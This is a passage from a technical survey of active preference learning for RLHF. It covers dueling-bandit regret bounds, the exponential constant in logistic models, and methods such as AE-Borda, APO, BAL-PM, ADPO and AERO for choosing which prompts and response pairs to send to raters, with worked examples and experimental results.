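$$\hat\theta \cdot \big(\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')\big) + \beta\, \big\|\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')\big\|_{V^{-1}} > 0 .$$

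A response could still be best if the most favorable estimate of its lead over every other response is positive. Among these responses, the algorithm compares the pair whose estimated reward difference has the widest uncertainty range. If only one response remains, the algorithm shows it twice, which incurs no regret.

This test is slightly looser than plausible optimality, which requires a single reward function that fits the data and makes $y$ best against all its rivals at once. Suppose the features of a response M lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. Under any linear reward, M's reward is the average of theirs, so M can never be strictly the best. But M always beats the worse of the two, so if the data don't determine which one is worse, M passes the test against each of them and remains a candidate. The looser test is easier to compute, and the regret proof still holds with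 it.

Saha points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm would converge to the wrong pair if it treated each ordered pair of responses as a single option, with a win for the first response as the payoff. The first response is most likely to win when the best response is paired with the worst, so the algorithm would keep showing users the worst response, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

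### Why regret grows as $d\sqrt{T}$

Given the confidence bound, the proof of the regret bound is short. It assumes that the confidence bound holds for every pair in every round, which happens with high probability.

The best response $y^*$ always remains among the responses that could still be best, because its true reward advantage over any other response is at least zero, and the most favorable estimate of that advantage is at least as large as the true value.

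Next, consider either response $y$ in the pair that the learner shows. It passed the test against $y^*$, so the estimate $\hat\theta$ puts $y^*$ ahead of it by at most $\beta \|\phi(x,y^*) - \phi(x,y)\|_{V^{-1}}$. The true lead can exceed the estimated lead by the same amount again. Hence

$$g(y) \;\le\; 2\beta\, \|\phi(x,y^*) - \phi(x,y)\|_{V^{-1}} \;\le\; 2\beta\, w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is the width of the pair on display. The last step uses the selection rule. Both $y$ and $y^*$ were in the running, and the learner picked the widest pair available, so no pair of survivors is wider than $w_t$. Since this holds for each of the two responses, it bounds their average regret and also the regret of the worse one.

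It remains to show that the widths can't stay large for long, which is the job of the elliptical potential lemma. Adding a comparison to the data matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1 + w_t^2$. But the determinant can't grow very fast. Each feature difference has a length of at most 2, so after $T$ rounds the diagonal entries of $V$ sum to at most $4T$, and a determinant is largest when that total is spread evenly over the $d$ directions. Therefore

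$$\sum_t \log(1 + w_t^2) \;\le\; d \log \frac{4T}{d} .$$

The sum starts after an opening phase in which the algorithm compares random pairs until $V$ has at least one unit of data in every direction. From then on, $w_t^2 \le 4$, which implies $w_t^2 \le 2.5 \log(1 + w_t^2)$. So $\sum_t w_t^2$ is at most $2.5\, d \log(4T/d)$. With 10 features, the average squared width is at most 0.15 over 1,000 rounds and 0.0027 over 100,000.

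Adding up the regret and applying Cauchy–Schwarz one last time gives

$$R_T \;\lesssim\; t_0 + 2\beta \sum_t w_t \;\le\; t_0 + 2\beta \sqrt{T \sum_t w_t^2} \;\le\; t_0 + 2\beta \sqrt{2.5\, d\, T \log(4T/d)},$$

where $t_0$ is the length of the opening phase. Since $\beta$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d \log T}$, regret is of order $\kappa\, d \sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. One factor of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the noise in estimating $d$ weights and the other from having $d$ directions to explore.

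The opening phase can be long, because its length $t_0$ grows with the inverse square of the variation in the feature direction where random pairs of responses differ least. Network embeddings tend to have many nearly redundant directions, so $t_0$ is probably large for them unless one compresses the features first.

### What no algorithm can beat

Saha also proves that every algorithm has a regret of at least order $\sqrt{dT}$ on some problems. The proof converts a dueling bandit algorithm into an algorithm for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees numerical payoffs. Suppose that each payoff is the reward plus independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed. The chance that the first of two such payoffs is larger is then exactly $\sigma(r - r')$, the Bradley-Terry probability. The learner can therefore run any dueling algorithm by trying both responses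 in turn and reporting only which payoff was larger. If the dueling algorithm had regret of lower order than $\sqrt{dT}$ on every problem, the converted algorithm would too, but earlier work had shown that this is impossible for linear bandits with numerical payoffs.

That leaves a gap of $\sqrt{d}$ to the upper bound. The extra $\sqrt{d}$ arises because the value of $\beta$ above has to cover errors in all possible directions at once. With only $K$ responses per round, a learner needs to cover only the differences between those responses, and $\sqrt{\log K}$ can replace $\sqrt{d}$. Saha's second algorithm achieves this by sorting its comparisons into stages, so that the choice of comparisons within a stage does not depend on their answers. If the set of responses is unlimited, a higher lower bound closes the gap. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite one of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

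Language models can write an unlimited number of responses, but a learner that picks from 100 samples has only 4,950 pairs to consider. The logarithm of 4,950 is 8.5, while the feature dimension is in the thousands, so in theory the staged algorithm should be much better. But Saha reports that Maximum-Informative-Pair often did better in simulations, and that the staged algorithm overtook it only as the number of features grew.

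Showing more than two responses and asking for the best one doesn't improve the rate either, because the $\sqrt{dT}$ lower bound holds for any number of responses. The bound applies only when the rater names just a winner, so it doesn't cover full rankings like the ones OpenAI's contractors gave for InstructGPT.

### The price of near-certain choices

The constant $\kappa$ looks harmless in these bounds, but it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. (Papers differ on the letter. Some, Saha's among them, write $\kappa$ for the smallest slope, so that $1/\kappa$ appears in the bound.) The slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$, and its inverse is $e^{\Delta} + 2 + e^{-\Delta}$. The inverse slope is also proportional to the number of labels needed to measure a reward difference by asking about the same pair over and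 over:

| True reward difference | Better response wins | Inverse slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

When one response nearly always wins, the learner can estimate the size of the reward difference only from the rare comparisons that the other response wins. At a difference of 10, this happens about once in 22,000 comparisons.

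Even a modest range of reward differences greatly weakens the guarantee. Under Saha's scaling, with $\theta^*$ of length 1, the proof must allow for estimated reward differences of up to 4, which makes $\kappa$ about 57. For 10 features and 90% confidence, the theorem's bound on total regret is then higher than the largest possible regret for about the first 90 million rounds. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows but gives very little information about its size. In simulations of 1,500 rounds with 10 features, the same algorithm already had much lower regret than several earlier dueling bandit methods.

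Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential constant reflects a real weakness in how many algorithms choose the second response, rather than an artifact of the proofs. A common design draws the first response from the current policy and the second from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, its response wins almost every time. For example, responses with rewards of 8 and 10 beat a reference response with a reward of 0 in 99.97% and 99.995% of comparisons, and telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of labels. If the two responses are compared with each other instead, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to show which is better.

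Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore raises the quality of the second response in stages. In each stage, a policy in training generates the first response and a fixed policy, the sampler, generates the second. The training loss is the DPO loss plus a bonus for the trained policy's predicted win rate against the sampler, whereas earlier methods gave a bonus for predicted reward. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the new sampler.

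To see why stages help, suppose the sampler's responses have a reward of 0 and the best response has a reward of 10. If a stage brings the policy's win rate to within 10 points of the best response's, the policy wins about 90% of the time, a lead of 2.2 in reward. With that policy as the sampler, the next stage reaches 4.4, and two more reach 8.8. No stage has to distinguish win rates as close as 99.97% and 99.995%. Once the sampler is good enough that a response leads it by no more than 1, a lemma in the paper guarantees that the response's shortfall in reward is at most $20 R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards. This factor grows linearly with the range, whereas the factor in older proofs grew exponentially.

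The number of comparisons needed for a simple regret of $\epsilon$ is then of order $d R_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, which still grows steeply with $R_{\max}$. With a regret bound of $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, the number of comparisons grows as $\kappa^2$, or roughly $e^{2R_{\max}}$. This exponential is smaller than the seventh power at a range of 5 (22,000 against 78,000) but larger at a range of 10 (485 million against 10 million). The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, whereas Saha assumes that rewards are, so it isn't simply an improved version of the earlier bound.

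The advice about the second response has some experimental support. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model as the rater. In one version both responses came from the current policy, and in the other the second came from the starting model. After the second round, both versions beat the starting model about 87% of the time. After the third, the first version beat it 91% of the time and the second 89%, and the second version's rewards had barely changed since the previous round.

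Ben Yahmed and colleagues handle the constant differently. Late in learning, a good algorithm compares the best response with itself or with close rivals, where the logistic curve is steepest and its inverse slope is 4. Lopsided comparisons should therefore add only a fixed amount of regret, early in learning. Their algorithm, GINOP, compares the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about their difference. For linear rewards, they prove a regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. The first term matches the lower bound for an unlimited number of responses, and a learner that observed numerical rewards would get the same rate.

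The second term doesn't grow with $T$, but it can be very large. With rewards between −5 and 5 and 10 features, $\kappa d^3$ is about 22 million, and $d\sqrt{T}$ takes nearly 5 trillion rounds to reach that size. The practical benefit probably comes from avoiding unnecessary exploration. Older algorithms include $\kappa$ in the confidence width that guides their choices, so they explore far more than they need to. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 responses and 10 features, GINOP had lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair and two other algorithms that use $\kappa$ this way.

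### Two ways to be uncertain about four responses

The earlier example with four responses shows what the test for survivors changes. Suppose the learner's reward estimates for A, B, C and D are 1.0, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. The estimates are correct, but the learner doesn't know this. The four errors are independent and normally distributed, so the variance of a reward difference is the sum of the two responses' variances. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the first response's chance of winning as the reward difference varies over its plausible values.

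| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of the win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| (A,C) | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| (A,D) | 2.2 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| (B,C) | 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| (B,D) | 2.0 | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| (C,D) | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.21 |

Infomax compares the pair whose preference is most uncertain, here C and D. D could be well above or well below C, so the answer is informative about D's reward. But it does little to identify the best response, because under these beliefs A has about a 64% chance of being best, B 35%, D 1% and C almost none.

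With a confidence width of two standard deviations, the test for survivors removes C and D before the learner uses uncertainty to choose a pair. D's most favorable lead over A is −2.2 + 2 × 1.02 = −0.16, which is negative, so D is removed. C fails by a much larger margin. B's most favorable lead over A is −0.2 + 2 × 0.54 = 0.88, so B survives and the learner compares it with A.

We can value each question by how much knowing the exact answer would raise the expected reward of the learner's choice. A learner that had to choose now would pick A. Knowing exactly how A and B differ would raise the expected reward by 0.13, because B often turns out to be better. Knowing exactly how C and D differ would raise it by about 0.005. Asking about C and D also shows the user two bad responses.

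The result depends on the confidence width. If the width is 2.2 standard deviations instead of 2, D survives, and the widest pair of survivors is B and D. The $\beta$ in Saha's theorem is much larger, at more than 50 standard deviations with 10 features and 10,000 rounds. An algorithm that used this $\beta$ would rule out almost no responses for a long time, and until then it would behave like a rule that picks the widest pair. For the test to help with a realistic number of comparisons, the width has to be narrower than the proof allows.

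Assuming independent errors also makes infomax look worse than it sometimes is. If C and D differ in the same features as A and B, the learner also learns about A and B from a label on C and D, and may do so faster when C and D differ more. Scheid and colleagues have this situation in mind when they recommend comparisons that include worse responses.

### Designs fixed before the first label

Under all of these rules, the learner needs one answer before choosing the next pair. Scheid and colleagues think this is unrealistic for annotation campaigns, where a team sends out thousands of comparisons at once. Their method, ODPO, chooses the whole set of pairs before anyone labels them. This is possible because the width $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ depends on which pairs the learner asks about and not on the answers.

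ODPO starts from a collection of prompts with several responses each and looks for the mix of pairs that makes the largest width in the collection as small as possible. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz says that, with the right mix, $T$ labels bring every width down to $\sqrt{d/T}$, and a simple iterative procedure called Frank–Wolfe finds a mix that is nearly as good. After labeling, the learner fits $\hat\theta$ once and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. That response's true shortfall is at most $\beta$ times its width against the best response. With $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d}$, the simple regret on the worst prompt is of order

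$$\sqrt{d} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{T}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

They also prove that no method can beat $d/\sqrt{T}$ on every problem. The two bounds scale the same way with $d$ and $T$, but their constants differ by a factor of nearly 18,000.

Dividing Saha's cumulative regret bound of $d\sqrt{T}$ by $T$ also gives $d/\sqrt{T}$. So a learner that uses no labels until the end matches the rate of one that adapts after each label, at least by this worst-case measure. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it covers the worst prompt, while the converted bound covers only the average one.

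The guarantee requires having all the prompts in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, Scheid and colleagues show that no selection rule brings regret on the worst prompt down to zero. For example, a feature may matter for only one prompt, which appears once, and a single noisy label isn't enough to learn that feature's effect on reward. Saha avoids this problem by drawing responses at random from a fixed distribution and counting regret over all rounds, so high regret on one prompt has little effect.

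What adaptivity buys shows up on problems that are easier than the worst case. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set the learner the task of getting the order right for every pair in a collection. They observe that the width of a confidence interval is a poor guide to what is left to learn. If a reward difference lies somewhere between 1 and 5, its interval is wide but the order is already certain. If it lies between −0.3 and 0.5, the interval is narrow and the order is open. Their greedy rule therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

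$$\text{confidence width} - |\text{estimated reward difference}| .$$

Their worked example has $d$ pairs, each with its own feature. The reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. The number of labels needed to determine which response in a pair is better is proportional to one over the squared reward difference. A rule based only on interval widths keeps all the intervals equally narrow, so it uses as many labels on each easy pair as on the hard one, for a total of $d/\epsilon^2$. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs after a few labels each and needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. A design fixed in advance can't reduce the number of labels this way because nobody knows beforehand which pair is the hard one.

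Adaptive data complicate the statistics. Zhao and Jun's second, more elaborate algorithm has a general guarantee, but it ends by collecting new labels on every pair it has already used. The confidence bound in their proof is invalid for comparisons that depended on earlier answers, so the final reward model has to be fit to the new labels alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the main phase. Both papers discuss adapting in batches as a compromise, where each batch of pairs is sent out after the previous batch has been labeled.

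Adaptivity has a more basic advantage for a live service, because a fixed design keeps showing the same share of poor responses until the last label, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to $T$.

With a width of two standard deviations, the greedy rule gives (A,B) a score of 0.88 and (C,D) a score of 1.81, so it selects C and D for comparison, as infomax does. This is the right choice for Zhao and Jun's purpose because they want both pairs ordered correctly, and the order of C and D is less certain than that of A and B. They object to measures like simple regret because a reward model can rank the best of three responses first and still put the other two in the wrong order.

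## Choosing which prompts to ask about, and when not to ask

Most of the selection rules so far take the prompt as given and choose which two responses to compare. But a label on one prompt can be worth much more than a label on another. If a model's best answer to an arithmetic question is already clear, another comparison won't change what users see. A comparison could change a lot when the model has five plausible ways to explain a diagnosis and there is little evidence about which one people prefer. An annotation team can therefore choose which prompts to send out, and a chat service can choose when to ask for a comparison.

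### How much the best response could be worth

Zhao and Jun list Mehta and colleagues among the first to formalize active learning for RLHF. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, scores a response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random from all possible responses to the same prompt. This score is the contextual Borda function,

$$b(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \text{uniform}}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

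In the earlier example, responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, and Borda scores of 0.71, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.29. Under the Bradley-Terry model a higher reward always means a higher Borda score, so the best response is the same by either measure.

Comparing $y$ with a random opponent simplifies the statistics. The response $y$ wins with probability $b(x,y)$, so each result is a noisy measurement of one response's score. The learner can therefore measure uncertainty separately for each response, which it can't do when estimating rewards.

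AE-Borda estimates the scores with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the score of an untested response from results on similar prompts and responses, and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The learner turns these into an upper bound $u_t(x,y)$ and a lower bound $\ell_t(x,y)$ on every score. It then picks the prompt with the largest value of

$$\max_y u_t(x,y) - \max_y \ell_t(x,y).$$

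Suppose a prompt has two responses, one with a score between 0.68 and 0.74 and the other with a score between 0.20 and 0.60. The highest upper bound is 0.74 and the highest lower bound is 0.68, so the gap is 0.06. On a second prompt, the ranges are 0.45 to 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.70, so the gap is 0.30. The learner asks about the second prompt because its gap is larger. The widest single range, 0.20 to 0.60, is on the first prompt, but that response can't be the best one, so its exact score doesn't matter.

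For the chosen prompt, the learner compares the response that has the highest upper bound with a random response. When the labels run out, the final policy gives each prompt the response that reached the highest lower bound in any round.

Mehta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{T}}\Big(B + \Phi_T\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

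$\Phi_T$ is the most information that $T$ noisy observations could give about the reward, $B$ limits how irregular the reward and the Borda function can be, and $L$ converts a shortfall in Borda score into a shortfall in reward. For a linear kernel, $\Phi_T$ is of order $d \log T$, so the bound shrinks as $d/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the squared exponential kernel, $\Phi_T$ is of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$. With ten dimensions and 10,000 labels, that is about 40 billion, so the guarantee is useful only when there are very few dimensions.

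The proof relies mostly on the rule for choosing prompts. If all the confidence bounds hold, then for any prompt, the best Borda score is at most the highest upper bound, and the final policy's score is at least the highest lower bound. The policy's shortfall is therefore no larger than the gap between these two bounds in any round. The learner always asks about the prompt with the largest gap, and that gap is at most the width of the interval for the response under test. The smallest of these widths over $T$ rounds can't exceed their average, which falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. This limits the shortfall even on prompts the learner never asked about, provided that its model generalizes to them.

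That proviso is a strong assumption. The reward and the Borda function must both be smooth with respect to the same kernel, and the smoothness of one doesn't guarantee that of the other. Mehta and colleagues checked this numerically on 1,000 random reward functions. The Borda function was smoother than the reward 89% of the time with one-dimensional prompts and responses, and every time in higher dimensions. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), Das, Chakraborty and colleagues object that the assumption fails in general when rewards are linear in the features, since an average of logistic curves is not linear.

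The constant $L$ can also be very large. In the four-response example, differences in reward are between five and six times as large as differences in Borda score. But if most opponents are terrible, good responses almost always win, so their Borda scores are all just below 1. Against opponents with a reward of 0, responses with rewards of 9 and 10 have Borda scores 0.00008 apart, so $L$ is about 13,000. Like $\kappa$, $L$ grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

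### AE-Borda with a language model

A uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish, and any real sentence beats it, so AE-Borda-DPO, the version for language models, draws the opponents from the reference policy. It trains with DPO, so it estimates rewards from the policy's own probabilities.

Mehta and colleagues estimate uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random 5% of the units in one layer each time the model runs. The method treats a response as uncertain if its log-probability varies a lot from run to run, and it places the bounds four standard deviations from the mean. At each training step, it scores 96 prompts and sends the 32 with the largest gaps for labeling. The team chose dropout over ensembles because it needs less memory. In a test on 20,560 clues from the quiz show Jeopardy!, log-probabilities varied most for incorrect answers, which gives some support to using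 dropout.

Mehta and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in place of a human rater, and had GPT-4o judge the trained models against the model before DPO. They trained GPT-2 on four datasets (chat prompts, Reddit posts, haiku instructions and Jeopardy! clues), Pythia-2.8B on the chat prompts and clues, and Llama-3-8B on the Reddit posts and haikus. They report that AE-Borda-DPO consistently beat uniform sampling, especially late in training, and that their methods can improve performance by over 13% relative to the baselines. On Jeopardy!, the win rate hardly moved, and the gain was that the model more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong. But they call the results "somewhat noisy with high standard error", because they couldn't do many runs.

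The language model experiments changed the choice of prompts and the choice of responses together, so they can't show how much the choice of prompts contributed. A simulation with ten random reward functions isolated that contribution by testing AE-Borda against a version that chose responses the same way but took prompts at random. After 500 comparisons, AE-Borda had lower median regret and lower worst-prompt regret. This is decent evidence for AE-Borda's rule for choosing prompts, though only with one-dimensional prompts and responses.

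Mehta and colleagues also used Llama-7B and existing pairs of responses to test which kind of uncertainty is more useful for choosing prompts. They compared a version of the gap rule with a rule that picks the prompts whose responses have the most variable log-probabilities, whether or not this affects which response is best. The gap rule did better on both the chat and the Reddit data, but these results were noisy too. In this version the standard deviations add up over the tokens of a response, so both rules probably favor prompts with long responses.

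### What random prompts can miss

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly, which makes active selection look more attractive. In their example, there are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and rewards depend on two features. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$ on $N-1$ ordinary prompts and $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ on one unusual prompt. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

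A learner that never draws the unusual prompt gets no data on the second feature. If the better response also wins every comparison, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights predict the right winner on every ordinary prompt, but on the unusual prompt they score the better response $\alpha/2 $ below the worse one. The policy therefore gives the worse response and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward.

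The chance of missing the unusual prompt with $T$ random labels is $(1-1/N)^T$, or 0.61 for 1,000 prompts and 500 labels. The proof also requires every label to favor the better response. It sets $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so each label favors the better response with probability $1-1/N$. The chance of both events is then $(1-1/N)^{2T}$, or 0.37. The theorem's "with high probability" relies on its assumption that there are far fewer labels than prompts. With 50 labels, the chance of both events is 0.90.

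The condition on the labels is mostly a technicality. If a few labels are the opposite, the data don't determine the second weight, and a learner with ordinary regularization sets it to zero and makes the same mistake.

Das and colleagues measure regret on the worst prompt, and the mistake matters much less on average. With 1,000 equally common prompts, the loss is $\alpha/2 = 6.9$ on the unusual prompt but 0.0069 on average. With $N$ prompts, the average is $\log(N-1)/N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. So the example doesn't show that random sampling is inadequate for average quality. It also relies on a feature that matters for only one prompt. If 1% of the prompts shared the feature, 500 random labels would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

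Das and colleagues' own method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), asks about the prompt and response pair with the widest confidence interval in the whole collection. In the example, it would select the unusual prompt almost immediately and, over time, use about half of its labels there. That makes sense if the goal is to do well on the worst prompt, but it is a strange way to improve average quality, since annotators would compare the same two responses hundreds of times.

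In return, APO's shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithms and the scale of the weights. The bound for AE-Borda grows in proportion to $\kappa$, so at $\kappa = 57$, the value from the earlier example, the factor drops from 57 to about 7.5. The improvement comes from accounting more carefully for how much each label reveals, with less weight given to lopsided comparisons, where the logistic curve is flat. APO also chooses both responses, whereas AE-Borda picks one at random.

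In their experiments, Das and colleagues selected batches from a fixed collection of pairs. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the rater. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The policy trained with 10% selected by APO won 60% of the time against the policy trained with a random 40%.

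Gemma-2B gave the same 60:40 result on chat prompts, with 2,000 labels for each method. But the training set was built to make selection matter, with near-ties making up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the source data. The APO paper notes that random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting. The comparison shows that APO can avoid uninformative pairs when there are many of them, but it probably overstates the gain on ordinary data.

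### Information that doesn't change the policy

APO's rule for linear rewards doesn't check whether either response could be the best. For the four responses and uncertainties given earlier, it would compare B and D, the pair with the widest uncertainty, although D is almost certainly not the best. Das and colleagues also describe APO-Gen, a variant for more general preference models, which first drops the responses that the data have ruled out and stops asking about a prompt once only one response remains.

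Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, set aside the policy altogether and try to learn the reward model with as few labels as possible. Their method, BAL-PM, picks from a pool of existing pairs the one that maximizes

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{information about the reward model}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\hat H(\text{prompts chosen so far, plus this one})}_{\text{variety of prompts}} .$$

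Here $p_k$ is the $k$th ensemble model's probability that the first response wins, $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$, $H$ is entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The information term is zero for the two boat names in the earlier example and 0.49, out of a possible 0.69, for the two tax explanations.

BAL-PM includes the variety term because labels come in batches. The learner's uncertainty estimates stay the same while it fills a batch, so if one tax question has the highest information score, the learner will probably pick a dozen similar ones next. Melo and colleagues list this redundancy and poor uncertainty estimates among the reasons Gleave and Irving found no benefit from the information term alone. BAL-PM represents each prompt by the language model's internal features and updates the variety term after every pick, which steers the batch toward kinds of prompts it has not covered.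 APO's practical version also fixes its uncertainty estimates within a batch but does not correct for redundancy.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to learn the reward model on human judgments of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on human judgments of news articles. Most work on active exploration lacks results like these from real human choices. But neither term in the formula depends on which response the policy would give, and selecting by the information term, like infomax, would send C and D to the rater. The reward model's gains therefore may not carry over to the policy. They are more useful to a team that plans to reuse the reward model elsewhere, since that team will also need accurate scores for mediocre responses.

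### When the answer is already clear enough

A chat service can't use these prompt rules, but it could use a rule for when to ask, like the one in APPO, a theoretical algorithm by Ji and colleagues. For each prompt, APPO pairs a random response with the one that has the largest optimistic lead over it. A rater compares the two only if the pair's uncertainty width, $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$, exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

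The guarantee depends on $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero shortfall, which is 0.2 in the four-response example. When the learner doesn't ask, the response that Ji and colleagues count toward regret has a shortfall of at most $2\beta\Gamma$, where $\beta$ is the multiplier in the confidence bound. If the learner sets $\Gamma$ low enough that $2\beta\Gamma < \Delta$, this shortfall must be zero, because no response has a shortfall between zero and $\Delta$. All the regret then comes from rounds in which the learner asks.

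Each question adds at least $\Gamma^2$ to the sum of squared widths, and the elliptical potential lemma limits this sum to order $d$, so the number of questions is at most of order $d/\Gamma^2$. Since $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, the threshold $\Gamma$ must be of order $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, which gives the query bound of $d^2/\Delta^2$ mentioned earlier. Regret over $n$ questions is of order $d\sqrt{n}$, which gives the regret bound of $d^2/\Delta$. Neither bound grows with $T$.

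In the 2024 preprint, the proof counts questions on the assumption that every pair shown to the rater has a width of at least $\Gamma$. That assumption may fail, because APPO replaces the first response with a draw from its current policy before asking the rater.

$\Delta$ is a bigger problem in practice. The learner has to know it in advance to set the threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if it is unknown. For language models it must be tiny, since some prompt will always have two excellent responses that are almost equally good. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit with ten features is 2,500 questions if $\Delta$ is 0.2 and 100 million if $\Delta$ is 0.001.

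The practical version, ADPO, drops the confidence widths. It trains a language model with DPO and computes the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. If the difference is below 1.5, meaning that the model gives its preferred response less than an 82% chance of winning, ADPO collects a human label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a human label. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are equal and ADPO collects a label for every pair. It collects fewer as the model becomes more confident.

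A small predicted difference isn't the same as epistemic uncertainty, though. ADPO would keep selecting the two boat names for comparison forever, and it would never select a pair that the model had confidently ranked the wrong way. A similar rule did no better than random selection in Gleave and Irving's test.

Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on about 62,000 existing comparisons and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

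| Method | Human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000 | 58.46 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and scored slightly higher, but the last row of the table suggests that choosing the comparisons contributed nothing. When ADPO skipped the confident pairs instead of labeling them itself, it scored slightly lower than DPO did with fewer labels and no selection. The gain came from the model's own labels, and TruthfulQA accounted for all of it. ADPO raised the score on that benchmark from 41.9 to 45.5, but averaged 0.3 points below DPO on the other five. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Ji and colleagues claim only that ADPO matches DPO with about half the queries, which is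 a fairer description.

Plain DPO also gained almost nothing from its last 26,000 labels, so there was little for a better choice of comparisons to improve on.

### Splitting the prompts between raters and the reward model

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, keep the idea of machine labels for easy cases but use a reward ensemble to decide which cases are easy. In each round, the current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. The ensemble has 20 heads, and each head votes for the response it scores highest. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the prompt's vote entropy is

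$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

The entropy of the votes is 0 if the heads all agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses, and 1.61 if five responses get four votes each. Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, then finds the cutoff that best separates the 128 prompts into high-entropy and low-entropy groups.

For prompts above the cutoff, AERO picks one response by Thompson sampling, as Liu and colleagues' SEA does, and pairs it with the response whose reward difference from the first is most uncertain. The rater then compares the two. For prompts below the cutoff, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's labels, so it can't reinforce its own errors.

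AERO also discards a pair if the typical head gives each response a 29% to 71% chance of winning. This test would remove the boat names but not the tax explanations, because each head gives one explanation a high chance of winning, even though the heads differ on which one. Untrained heads give nearly even odds on every pair, so AERO turns the filter off for the first eight rounds and sends every prompt to the rater.

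Vote entropy is closer to what matters for the policy than BAL-PM's information term, because heads that agree on the best response can disagree about all the others without raising the entropy. But it ignores how much would be lost by choosing the wrong response. If ten heads vote for one answer and ten for a near-copy with different punctuation, the entropy is 0.69, the same as if the two answers gave opposite medical advice. AE-Borda's gap would be small for the near-copies, as long as the learner knew roughly how good they were.

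Singhal and colleagues tested three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the win rates in percent, adjusted for length, with the number of rater labels in brackets:

| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
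| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

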